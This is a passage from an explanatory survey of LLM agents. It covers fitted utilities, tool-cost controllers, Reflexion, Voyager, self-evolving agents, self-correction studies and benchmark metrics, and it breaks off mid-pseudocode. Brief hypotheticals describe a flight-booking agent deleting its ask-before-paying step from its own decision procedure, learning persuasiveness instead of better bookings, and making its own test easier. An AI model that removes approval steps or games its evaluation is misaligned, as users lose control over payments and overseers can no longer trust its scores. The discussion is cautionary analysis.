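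Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome, including political policies and the survival of animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, which supports the original result.

Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome. Each comparison used one outcome that the model ranked highly and one that it ranked low. Three other models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcomes. Good incentives might fail to improve the entries if the models were already writing as well as they could, so the researchers also tried other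 changes to the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" instead of "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. Preferences that are clear in one setting may therefore have no effect in another. However, the experiment measured effort, and an agent might still pick a preferred outcome from a list even if it does not work harder for it.

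*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' choices in the last round of several games with predictions based on their answers to separate questions about their preferences. A player in the last round has no future moves to plan for, so poor planning cannot explain a mismatch. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with.

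### What a fitted utility shows about a decision

A fitted utility function summarises a model's choices. If it predicts new choices of the same kind, a designer can use it to detect a bias before an agent goes into use. This does not mean that the model calculates utilities when it decides.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied decisions more like those an agent makes. They gave four models descriptions of patients and asked the models to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate prompt, they asked for the probability that the patient was ill. From both answers, they could estimate how much weight each kind of mistake carried in the model's decisions.

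In a simplified case with no option to defer, a rational doctor diagnoses an illness whenever its probability is above 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20% if missing it is four times as bad as a false alarm. The researchers work backward from the threshold to the ratio. A model that starts diagnosing at 20% behaves as if a missed illness were four times as bad as a false alarm.

The table shows how often each model's decisions matched what a rational agent would do with the same stated probabilities and a given set of costs.

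| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with the true probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

How a model says it weighs mistakes is evidently a poor guide to its decisions. Fitted weights describe those decisions much better, especially when the prompt includes the probability.

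However, including the probability also changed the fitted costs. Without it, some models deferred nearly every case, as if the cost of deferring were close to zero. With it, they made more diagnoses, as if that cost were high. In a textbook utility-based agent, probabilities and utilities are separate, so a better forecast can change the decision but not the utility function. The models' behaviour is hard to reconcile with a stable utility function.

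Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an outcome's fitted utility from the model's internal activity, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. This shows that the activity contains information about the utilities, but not that the model uses that information to choose. Researchers could test whether it does by altering the relevant activity and checking whether the choice changes as predicted.

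### Scoring the options before acting

A designer can have the agent score its options instead of relying on preferences that are hard to measure. Several systems from 2022 to 2024 did this in different ways.

In 2022, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues gave 101 instructions to SayCan, the kitchen robot that multiplies usefulness scores by estimated chances of success. In a mock kitchen, it chose a suitable sequence of skills for 84% of the instructions and completed 74%. Without the estimated chances of success, it chose a suitable sequence for only 67%.

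Tree of Thoughts has the language model rate partial solutions to puzzles such as the game of 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then rates the chance of making 24 from those numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program keeps the five most promising options at each stage. Here, the remaining steps are 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. In tests by Yao, Yu and colleagues in 2023, GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 games this way, compared with 4% using ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

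The search produced about 5,500 tokens per game, nearly as many as 100 separate chain-of-thought attempts. At least one of those attempts was correct in only 49% of games. Most of the improvement over a single attempt could have come from extra computation, but the ratings clearly helped too.

DeLLMa, which Liu, Fu and colleagues introduced in 2024, comes closest to the textbook's utility-based agent. It has four steps:

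1. The language model lists the unknown factors that matter to the decision, such as next year's weather or crop prices.
2. It estimates how likely each possible value is.
3. It compares combinations of an action and a possible future, and the program fits a utility function to these comparisons.
4. The program calculates each action's expected utility and selects the highest.

DeLLMa was tested on choosing which fruit to grow and which shares to buy. Its accuracy was up to 40% higher than that of methods such as chain-of-thought prompting.

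*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) adds search to agents that use websites. The agent tries several actions, and a model that can process images rates how likely each resulting page is to lead to success. The agent continues from the most promising page and can go back to earlier ones. Search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the related WebArena tasks.

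Going back is easy on a simulated site, which the software can reset, but not after a non-refundable purchase on a real one.

Of these four systems, only DeLLMa separates how likely an outcome is from how good it would be. The others mainly estimate the chance of reaching a fixed goal, so they would also need a way to rate outcomes to choose between a cheap flight and a punctual one. Today's reasoning models often compare options in their written reasoning, without a separate search program. This can improve their choices, but it usually produces no score that a designer could adjust.

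### Can a language model supply the user's utilities?

An agent needs utilities before it can maximise expected utility. DeLLMa gets them from a language model's comparisons, and several newer systems ask a model to estimate what a person would pay, based on the person's description of their preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such estimates agree with one another.

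They asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. In the first, they asked for the most the person would pay for a single option. In the second, they presented two options with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the options equally attractive. If the answers come from one utility function, the two methods should agree.

Suppose the model estimates that the user of the flight-booking agent would pay up to £290 for flight A and £230 for flight B. If the fares are £200 and £120, A costs £90 less than the user would pay and B costs £110 less, so the agent should book B. But when the model is prompted to compare the flights directly, it estimates that B would have to be another £15 cheaper to match A, which implies that the agent should book A.

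Ford and colleagues found many disagreements like this in six models. They fitted a utility function to each set of answers, with no restriction on the value of each item. Depending on the model, the remaining error was 2% to 5% of the price for flights and 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2% to 12.5% of the comparisons, the two methods clearly favoured opposite options.

An error of 5% matters little when one flight is much better than another, but it can change the choice when two flights are about equally good. People are inconsistent about prices too, and the experiment didn't include any people, so it can't show whether a language model is worse than the user it stands in for. Ford and colleagues recommend checking a model's estimates against real people's judgements where possible.

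### Agents that count the cost of their own actions

More recent work applies the idea of utility to the agent's own operations, for example, to decide whether another search or tool call is worthwhile.

By default, language models are not good at deciding when to call a tool. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), models answered questions with a limited budget for tool calls. Their calls were poorly matched to the questions where a tool would help most, and some made the answers worse. The study also tested a separate estimator that predicts when the model needs outside information and uses those predictions to choose which calls to make within the budget.

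*Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026) puts the decision in the software around the model. A controller scores a small set of possible next actions, including stopping, by their expected gain, the resources they would use, the agent's uncertainty and whether they would repeat earlier work. For the flight-booking agent, running the same search twice would score badly because the second search would use as many resources as the first and add little.

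This controller didn't always beat strong agents without one, but it lets a designer see why the agent continued or stopped. The evidence is narrow, since the tests used only one search tool and only questions that require several facts. The controller's signals are the agent's own rough estimates, so an overconfident agent may stop too early.

These systems bring back an explicit utility calculation, but only for part of the decision. The price of a tool call is easy to put in a formula because it is usually known. How much a user minds missing dinner is harder to measure, and a controller that saves money on searches may never include it.

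### Who can inspect and change the trade-off

The three places differ in who can find out how the agent weighs its options and how hard it is to change the result.

| | Reward in training | Preferences in the trained model | Scoring before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect it | The developer who wrote or trained the reward function | Anyone who can query the model, but only by inference | The agent's designer, and users if the designer shows them |
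| How to change it | Train the model again | Prompt the model or fine-tune it | Edit the formula or the scoring prompt |
| Computation before use | Many complete runs of the agent | Many test questions to measure the preferences | Little, unless the scorer needs training |
| Extra computation per decision | None | None | Several more calls to a model, or many for a search |

Inspecting a trained model takes many questions. Ford and colleagues made 4,500 calls to each model, and Ajayi and colleagues needed about 420,000 for their 100 sets of outcomes. This need not be expensive, since Wang, Lobanova and colleagues spent about $800 on all 20 of their models. More seriously, the answers may not apply to the situations the agent will work in.

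Changing the preferences through a prompt is easy but unreliable. Yamin and colleagues told models exactly how bad each kind of medical mistake was. The models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but some moved too little, some too far and some the wrong way. Mahajan and colleagues gave models a written copy of the models' own ranking of values, which often made their choices match the ranking less well.

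Fine-tuning had a larger effect in one experiment. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to imitate the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Most people who build agents on another company's model can do this only to a limited extent, and their users can't do it at all.

A scoring step is the easiest to adjust if it contains an explicit exchange rate, which a simple rating from 1 to 10 does not. When the user of the flight-booking agent has less money to spare, the designer raises the rate from 0.2 to 0.4 points per pound, and the agent books flight B. This control requires extra computation at every decision. A few more model calls are probably worthwhile for a £200 flight, but may not be for an agent that makes thousands of small choices a day.

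## Performance measures and learning become benchmarks and self-reflection

A textbook learning agent improves by comparing its results with a standard that it can't change. Many LLM agents also learn from experience, but a language model often judges the results, and it may be the same model that chose the actions. Researchers still judge agents from outside, mostly with benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with a scoring method.

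### Why the standard is outside the agent

A learning agent has a performance element, which chooses actions, as well as a critic, a learning element and a problem generator. If Russell and Norvig's taxi makes a quick left turn across three lanes of traffic, the critic observes the shocking language of other drivers, and the learning element adds a rule that the turn was a bad action. The problem generator might suggest trying the brakes on different road surfaces.

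The agent needs a critic because percepts alone don't indicate success. A chess program may perceive that it has checkmated its opponent, but it needs a performance standard to count this as success. Russell and Norvig require the standard to be fixed and treat it as outside the agent, because the agent must not modify it to fit its own behaviour.

Some learning doesn't need this standard. The taxi can learn how quickly it slows down on a wet road by comparing its predictions with what happens. But when shaken passengers stop tipping, the taxi can learn to avoid violent manoeuvres only if the standard counts lost tips as bad. Similarly, the flight-booking agent can learn from tool results that a site holds seats for an hour, but those results don't show how much its user dislikes changing planes.

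### Voyager and Reflexion as learning agents

Two systems from 2023 have counterparts to most of these parts. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that sets itself tasks in Minecraft and saves the code that works. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that writes itself advice after a failed attempt.

| Textbook part | Voyager | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
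| Performance element | GPT-4, which writes code using saved skills | A language model, the "actor" |
| Critic | A second instance of GPT-4 | An "evaluator", which may be a program or a language model |
| Learning element | Code revision and the skill library | A language model that writes advice, and a memory that stores it |
| Problem generator | An automatic curriculum | None, since the tasks come from outside |

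Minecraft has no fixed goal, so GPT-4 proposes Voyager's tasks based on the agent's inventory, surroundings, and completed and failed tasks. Each task should lead to varied discoveries without being too hard. When GPT-4 writes code for the task, its prompt includes up to five relevant skills from the library. The game returns feedback, such as "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks", and the critic suggests what to change if the task is incomplete. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager asks for another task.

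*Voyager* reports that its agent found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. The agent made iron tools in all three runs and diamond tools in one. Replacing the curriculum with random tasks reduced the number of items by 93%, and removing the critic reduced it by 73%. The comparison with other agents is less informative than these two tests, because ReAct and Reflexion were developed for text-based tasks and had no curriculum to turn the vague aim of exploring into more specific ones.

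Voyager's skills also helped a different agent. AutoGPT, which splits a goal into subgoals, failed all 12 attempts at four new tasks. With Voyager's skill library, it succeeded in four of 12 attempts. Voyager stores what it learns as readable code, so another agent can use it without any change to a model's weights.

### A written lesson in place of a number

In reinforcement learning, a score changes the model's weights. Reflexion leaves the weights alone and has a language model turn the score into advice:

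```
lessons ← empty
repeat
    attempt ← ACTOR(task, lessons)
    score   ← EVALUATE(attempt)
    if score shows success then return attempt
    lesson  ← REFLECT(attempt, score, lessons)
    add lesson to lessons, keeping only the latest few
```

In one of Shinn and colleagues' examples, from the simulated household ALFWorld, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it sees both on desk 1 and picks up the mug, but then goes to desk 2 and tries to use a lamp that isn't there. After the attempt fails, it writes that it should have looked for the lamp first and that the lamp is on desk 1. On its second attempt, it goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug and turns on the lamp.

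A score of zero would show only that the attempt had failed. The written lesson identifies a likely mistake and a better action, so the agent can improve after one failure, whereas reinforcement learning usually needs many. But the lesson can be wrong. Here, the note about where the lamp was helped, but the advice about search order was unnecessary.

With up to 12 attempts per task, Reflexion completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, it scored 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. It scored 77% on MBPP, another programming benchmark, slightly below GPT-4's 80%. Its reflections weren't helpful on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts without improvement.

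The tests that Reflexion wrote for its own code help explain why its results differed between the programming benchmarks. Reflexion stopped revising its code once these tests passed, but code that passed was still wrong about 16% of the time on MBPP, compared with only 1% on HumanEval.

Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of the system and tested it on 50 hard problems in Rust, another programming language:

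| Runs its own tests | Writes a reflection | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Reflection helped only when the agent had test results to reflect on. Without them, it couldn't determine whether its code was correct and sometimes broke working programs. The evidence is limited because each eight-point difference represents only four problems, but later experiments on self-correction found similar failures.

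Developers still use Reflexion. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), for example, describes an agent that combines it with ReAct and keeps up to three written plans from earlier failures.

### Learning as any write to long-term memory

Because CoALA counts any write to long-term memory as learning, Sumers and colleagues include everything from saving a record to changing the agent's code:

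| What changes | Existing example | Possible change to the flight-booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic memory | Generative Agents saves events | Save a log of a failed booking |
| Semantic memory | Reflexion saves lessons | Note that a site rejects a certain card |
| Model weights | XTX trains a small model on its best games | Train on successful bookings |
| Prompts | APE works out instructions from examples | Rewrite the instructions for comparing fares |
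| Code for external actions | Voyager saves skills | Write a function that searches three sites |
| Code for retrieval | None known to Sumers and colleagues | Change how the agent selects notes |
| Code for learning or decision-making | None known to Sumers and colleagues | Change when the agent asks for approval |

This definition of learning is broader than the textbook's because what the agent saves to memory doesn't have to depend on feedback or improve anything. If the flight-booking agent misreads an error message and saves a false note about the user's card, CoALA still counts this as learning.

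Sumers and colleagues' warning about writing to procedural memory also applies to the agent's procedures for learning and decision-making. Suppose the flight-booking agent must ask its user before paying, and it finds that bookings finish sooner without this step. If it can edit its own decision procedure, it might remove the step from all later bookings and count the time saved as an improvement.

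In 2023, Sumers and colleagues knew of no LLM agent that learned in this way. By 2025, researchers had built several that modified their own code. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own Python code, and SICA, a programming agent that edits its own code and tools.

### What self-evolving agents change, and when

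Gao and colleagues define a self-evolving agent as one that uses its own experience to change itself, with the aim of performing better. The change has to last, so following a new instruction once doesn't count. Their definition is narrower than CoALA's, which doesn't require such an aim. Gao and colleagues describe fully autonomous self-evolution as an aspiration rather than the norm.

An agent can change four parts of itself:

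- **The model.** The Self-Challenging Agent writes problems, solves them and trains its model on the successful solutions.
- **The context.** Mem0 extracts facts from conversations and adds them to its memory, merges them with existing entries or deletes entries they contradict.
- **The tools.** SkillWeaver turns successful runs into reusable functions.
- **The architecture.** AFlow searches for better ways to arrange a series of model calls.

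Agents can learn during a task or between tasks. AdaPlanner predicts the feedback from each step and revises its plan when the actual feedback differs. Another method briefly trains a model on an example similar to its current problem, then restores the old weights. Learning between tasks lets an agent look for patterns across many attempts, but it comes too late to help with a task that has just failed.

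The signal that guides a change can be a number or text. It can come from the environment, or from inside the agent as a measure of confidence or an evaluator's opinion. In Gao and colleagues' notation, a strategy f uses this feedback r and the record of an attempt τ to turn one agent system Π into the next:

```
Πⱼ₊₁ = f(Πⱼ, τⱼ, rⱼ)
choose f to maximise  U(Π₀, T₀) + U(Π₁, T₁) + … + U(Πₙ, Tₙ)
```

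Gao and colleagues use the term "utility function" for U, which scores how well an agent system does on a task T. U plays the same role as the textbook's performance measure, since it is used to evaluate the agent as a whole and the agent need not use it to choose actions.

The agent learns from r, but the designer wants a high U. Suppose the flight-booking agent learns from its own ratings of how convincing its recommendations are, while U measures whether the user arrives on time and pays a fair price. The agent may become more persuasive without booking better flights.

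Some systems generate almost all of their feedback themselves. In one framework that Gao and colleagues describe, a model writes problems, solves them and grades its own solutions, then trains on the results. The model serves as problem generator, performance element and critic. The textbook's learning agent also has these parts, but its performance standard comes from outside the agent.

### When the same model acts and judges

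A critic needs both a standard for success and evidence about what happened. Either can come from outside the model:

| System | What sets the standard | Evidence about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion on HotpotQA's Wikipedia questions | The benchmark's correct answers | A comparison with the agent's answer |
| Reflexion on ALFWorld, in its best-performing version | The game's success signal and the designers' rule for detecting a stuck agent | The game |
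| Reflexion on programming | Tests written by the model | The result of running the code |
| Voyager | GPT-4's judgement of the task it set | The state of the game |
| A model that rereads its own answer | The model's judgement | Nothing new |

Voyager's critic shows that a model can judge well when it has outside evidence. The critic still made mistakes, such as not recognising spider string in the inventory as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. Human players could take over as critic, and their comments helped Voyager build structures it couldn't see.

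The last row of the table covers what researchers call intrinsic self-correction, in which the model has neither an outside standard nor new evidence. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares it with correction guided by the right answers. In the guided version, the software stopped the process as soon as the model's answer was correct. In the intrinsic version, the model reviewed and revised its answer twice without help. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions.

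| Model and benchmark | First answer | After intrinsic self-correction | With the right answers as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The guided version stops once it reaches the right answer, so it can't change that answer to a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions, it also gives the model another guess with one option ruled out. Huang, Chen and colleagues therefore argue that such gains don't demonstrate self-correction, and they include Reflexion among the methods that relied on correct answers. This criticism applies to Reflexion's HotpotQA results but not to its programming results, where the model wrote the tests itself.

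They also found that extra computation could explain apparent gains from criticism. When several copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers to GSM8K math problems, they reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses per question. Taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

### Self-correction in newer models

Later research is more mixed. Models can often fix an error but have trouble finding it. *AhaPro* (2026) cites evidence that models correct a mistake better when told where it is, and that reinforcement learning can train them to correct themselves. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and found that a range of open-weight models often corrected them as they continued writing (*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*).

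According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Tsui found that models often miss errors in their own output that they correct when the same errors appear to come from someone else. This "blind spot" had an average rate of 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. *Cross-Context Review* proposes moving the review to a separate session, which separates the critic from the actor, although the standard still comes from the same model.

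Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that the benefit of self-correction depends on how easily a model can check its answer. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. These values can be very hard to find, but a model can check them by putting them into the formula. The table compares this task with multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a difficult reasoning benchmark.

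| Model | Logical formulas, before → after | BBEH multiple choice, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 27.8% → 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 39.0% → 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 42.0% → 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% → 100% | 84.0% → 85.1% |

No one told the models whether their answers were right, but the formula provided a standard that didn't depend on a model's own judgment. The flight-booking agent has a similar standard when it checks that a flight lands before 6 p.m., but not when it decides whether a safer connection is worth another £45.

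Stronger models may gain less because their remaining errors are harder to fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Li's finding that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones. Stav and colleagues' results on BBEH questions without answer options fit this pattern. Gemini 3 Pro Preview corrected about 9% of its wrong answers, while the other four models corrected 14% to 24%.

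Accurate models also have more correct answers to lose. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses this as a formula:

```
change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate  −  A × harm rate
```

A is the accuracy of the first answers, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If revision corrects 40% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong, a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 17.5 percentage points, but one that starts at 95% loses almost 3.

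Zhang tested 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K. Some of the gains may not reflect better reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found that in small models, most of the apparent effect of self-correction came from changes in whether software could read the answer. Zhang counts unreadable answers as wrong, so such changes could contribute to those results too.

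An explicit critique can still help some small models. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding a critique before revision raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on a mathematics benchmark from 55.6% to 58.0%. Together, the experiments no longer support a blanket claim that models can't correct themselves, but an agent that relies on its own judgement needs to be tested on the kind of task it will do.

### Benchmarks as performance measures

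Researchers still evaluate agents against an outside standard. A benchmark's designers decide what counts as success, and the agent normally can't change their decision. The most common measure is the success rate, which Xi and colleagues discuss under the heading "Utility".

Success rates are easy to compare but, like goals, don't distinguish better successes from worse ones. Averages can also hide differences in reliability. Russell and Norvig describe two vacuum cleaners that keep a floor equally clean on average, one by doing a mediocre job all the time and the other by cleaning energetically and taking long breaks. Likewise, two agents that book flights can both succeed 90% of the time, though one fails unpredictably and the other fails only on flights with a connection.

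Self-evolving agents are also difficult to evaluate because they keep changing after a test. Gao and colleagues want benchmarks to develop along with the agents. This is compatible with the textbook's fixed standard if people revise the benchmark, but not if an agent can make its own test easier.

### A list of metrics does not rank agents

Newer evaluations measure more than success. Gao and colleagues list adaptivity, generalisation, efficiency and safety, among other goals. Another list covers cost, latency (how long the agent takes), accuracy, security and stability. The textbook has such lists too. For example, Russell and Norvig's slides suggest judging an internet shopping agent by price, quality, appropriateness and efficiency.

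A list is enough to rank two agents only if one is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. In the ALFWorld comparison by Huang, Liu and colleagues, SayCan completed more tasks than ReAct and cost less, so it was better on both. Usually, though, the metrics conflict. Suppose a company is choosing between two flight-booking agents:

| | Careful agent | Cheap agent |
|---|---|---|
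| Correct bookings | 92% | 88% |
| Computing cost per booking | £0.60 | £0.10 |

The careful agent costs 50p more per booking and gets four more bookings right in every hundred, so each extra correct booking costs £0.50 ÷ 0.04 = £12.50. The careful agent is the better choice if a mistake costs more than that, as it would with non-refundable tickets. If the agents only suggest flights and a person checks them, the cheaper one may be better. Choosing between the agents requires deciding how much to pay for accuracy, just as choosing between flights requires deciding how much to pay for punctuality.

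In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argued that evaluations should report cost together with accuracy. In a comparison on HumanEval that included Reflexion, they found that simple methods, such as running a model again when its code failed the example tests, could match more complicated agents at lower cost. When a benchmark reports only accuracy, readers can therefore credit an agent's design with gains that come from repeated attempts.

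Zhang's 2026 study goes a step further and writes the weights into a formula. The utility of revising answers, compared with keeping them, is:

```
share of answers fixed  −  λ × share of answers spoiled  −  η × extra computation
```

The weight λ sets how much spoiling a right answer counts relative to fixing a wrong one, and η sets how much computation counts against a policy. Zhang's experiments use λ = 1 and η = 0, so they rank policies by accuracy alone. Other weights can reverse the ranking. On BoolQ, revision fixed 96 of one model's answers and spoiled 40, which improved accuracy. With λ = 3, the same revisions score 96 − 3 × 40 = −24, and the model should keep its first answers.

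## What the new divisions assume, and what critics say

Zhang's formula can rank policies only after someone has chosen its weights. The surveys' lists of agent parts don't include such weights, and three assumptions help explain why: an agent should resemble a person, a general language model already supplies most of what the agent needs, and the agent's goal comes from a user's request.

### Resembling a person or acting rationally

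Russell and Norvig open their textbook by sorting definitions of AI in two ways. Some definitions concern thinking and others behaviour. Some measure success against people and others against an ideal of rationality. This gives four approaches:

| | Measured against people | Measured against rationality |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking** | Reproduce the steps of human thought, and check them against psychological experiments | Draw correct conclusions by logic |
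| **Acting** | Behave so much like a person that a questioner can't tell the difference, as in the Turing test | Choose the action with the best expected outcome |

Russell and Norvig choose acting rationally, which covers more than correct reasoning because some good actions involve no reasoning. Pulling a hand away from a hot stove, for example, works better as a reflex than after careful thought. Rationality also has a precise mathematical definition, which human behaviour lacks. They compare AI with aviation, which succeeded once engineers stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics.

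The human and rational standards can favour different actions. Suppose a user has a non-refundable £90 ticket for a flight with a connection, and a direct flight goes on sale for £40. The user would pay up to £70 to fly direct instead. The £90 is gone either way, so a rational agent buys the new ticket and leaves the user £30 better off. Many people would use the old ticket to avoid wasting it, and an agent that imitated them would too.

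Wang and colleagues mostly write about agents' resemblance to people. They object that earlier agents, unlike people, learned in restricted environments, and they say the central idea of the newer agents is to give language models human capabilities "to make them behave like humans and complete various tasks effectively". They thus treat resemblance and effectiveness as a single aim. Xi and colleagues introduce AI as a field that tries to replicate human-like intelligence, and they liken the language model to a human brain and the perception module to the sense organs.

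Wang and colleagues do use the word "rational" in their survey, where they aim to design "rational agent architectures" that help language models make the most of their capabilities. Here "rational" seems to mean well designed. The textbook uses the word for an agent's choices, judged by a performance measure, so an agent with a rational architecture in the survey's sense could still choose badly.

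Some agents should be judged by how closely they resemble people. When researchers gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real voters, they wanted it to answer like those voters. A simulated traveller should likewise keep the £90 ticket if most real travellers would.

For an agent that works on a user's behalf, resembling humans is at most a means to good results. Sumers and colleagues write that the designers of cognitive architectures imitated human perception, memory and planning to get flexible, rational behaviour. People are the best available example of general competence, so borrowing from them is a reasonable way to find ideas, but each borrowed part still needs testing. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, for example, giving a model a human role made it worse at following constraints. Imitation can also bring in human weaknesses. Van Duijn and colleagues remark that LLM agents are more like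 humans than computers in that they make mistakes and behave unpredictably.

Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, point out that a language model can produce the text a person would produce without going through the same process. A year of sensible flight bookings by an LLM agent is therefore weaker evidence about the next booking than the same record from a human assistant, whose behaviour the user can predict partly from knowing how people work.

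Xi and colleagues report the objection that attributing intentions to artificial agents is unscientific anthropomorphism, and the reply that doing so is sometimes the best way to explain what a system does. They also cite researchers who think that a language model, while predicting the next word, can partly infer the beliefs and intentions of whoever wrote the text. They define an agent as an entity that perceives, decides and acts, which avoids the dispute. This definition doesn't require a brain, so the human comparison comes from their framework and not from their concept of an agent.

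### One model for knowledge, prediction and judgement

According to Xi and colleagues, earlier research concentrated on algorithms and training for particular tasks, but the field lacked a general, powerful model to start from. They place language models alone at the second level of a scale called World Scope, whose five levels are a limited collection of text, internet-scale text, perception, physical action and social interaction. Adding perception and action could raise a model to the third and fourth levels, and having several agents interact could raise it to the fifth.

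On this view, designing an agent means adding what the model lacks. Arunkumar and colleagues similarly describe the model as a reasoning engine that designers can extend with external memory and ways to act. The lists of modules can be read as lists of what a language model is missing. A bare model doesn't retain earlier conversations and can't press a button, so designers add memory and tools. It readily ranks two flights when asked, so its lack of a utility function is less noticeable.

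The assumption has good support when it comes to knowledge. Wang and colleagues argue that LLM agents know enough about the world to act sensibly without training in a specific field, unlike agents trained by reinforcement learning. Sumers and colleagues add that this common sense reduces the need for human labelling and for trial and error. But they consider the model's knowledge and reasoning too limited on their own, so they connect it to memory and an environment.

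van Duijn and colleagues take the idea furthest. In their formal account, which they base on reinforcement learning, an agent has a policy that chooses actions, and its environment has a transition function and a reward function. They show how one language model with different prompts can play all three roles. The prompts below are examples for the flight-booking agent:

| Role | Possible prompt | Closest textbook part |
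|---|---|---|
| Policy | "Which flight should I book?" | Choice of action |
| Transition function | "What will happen if I book flight B?" | Transition model |
| Reward function | "How good is that result for the user?" | Utility function, if the agent uses the score to choose |

This is convenient, but the three answers can share the same mistake. Suppose a harmful booking goes through only if all three steps miss the problem, and each misses it 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of harmful bookings go through, but if one gap in the model's knowledge causes all three misses, 10% do. For example, a model that has never learned about an airport's long passport queues may propose a tight connection, predict that the user will make it and rate the result highly.

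Dignum and Dignum trace such gaps to the source of the model's knowledge. Language models mostly make sense because sensible people wrote much of their training text. If a model learned from a billion documents stating that 2 + 2 = 5, it would start to repeat the error. They warn that a model may follow whoever publishes the most on contested subjects such as vaccination. Developers can correct for some of this with further training, but an agent acts on the world, so the text it learned from has to match the world.

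Judgement is harder to supply in advance than knowledge. A model can learn facts about a flight that apply to every passenger, but how much a late arrival matters can differ even between two trips by the same passenger. Yamin and colleagues' medical experiments also suggest that models don't keep prediction and judgement separate.

### Goals that come from a request

Most descriptions of LLM agents begin with a goal that someone has already chosen. *Agentic AI*, an introductory web page from the engineering association IEEE, defines its subject by planning, tool use and memory, and describes planning as breaking a "stated goal" into ordered subtasks. The definition does not cover how the goal came to be stated or how complete that statement is.

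Dignum and Dignum give an example of what can go wrong when a user asks an agent to book flights to a conference. The first time, the agent books flights that arrive just before the opening session and leave just after the last one. The next time, it books a return flight on the morning of the final day because it is on sale, and the user never mentioned staying until the end. In another example, an agent has to arrange a meeting with someone who turns out to be busy, so it arranges one with somebody else when it should have tried another day.

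They recommend an older design, the belief–desire–intention (BDI) architecture, in which a program stores its goals explicitly. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are outcomes it would like to bring about, and intentions are the desires it has committed itself to pursuing. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, describes a loop that works roughly like this:

```
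repeat
    beliefs    ← REVISE(beliefs, percept)
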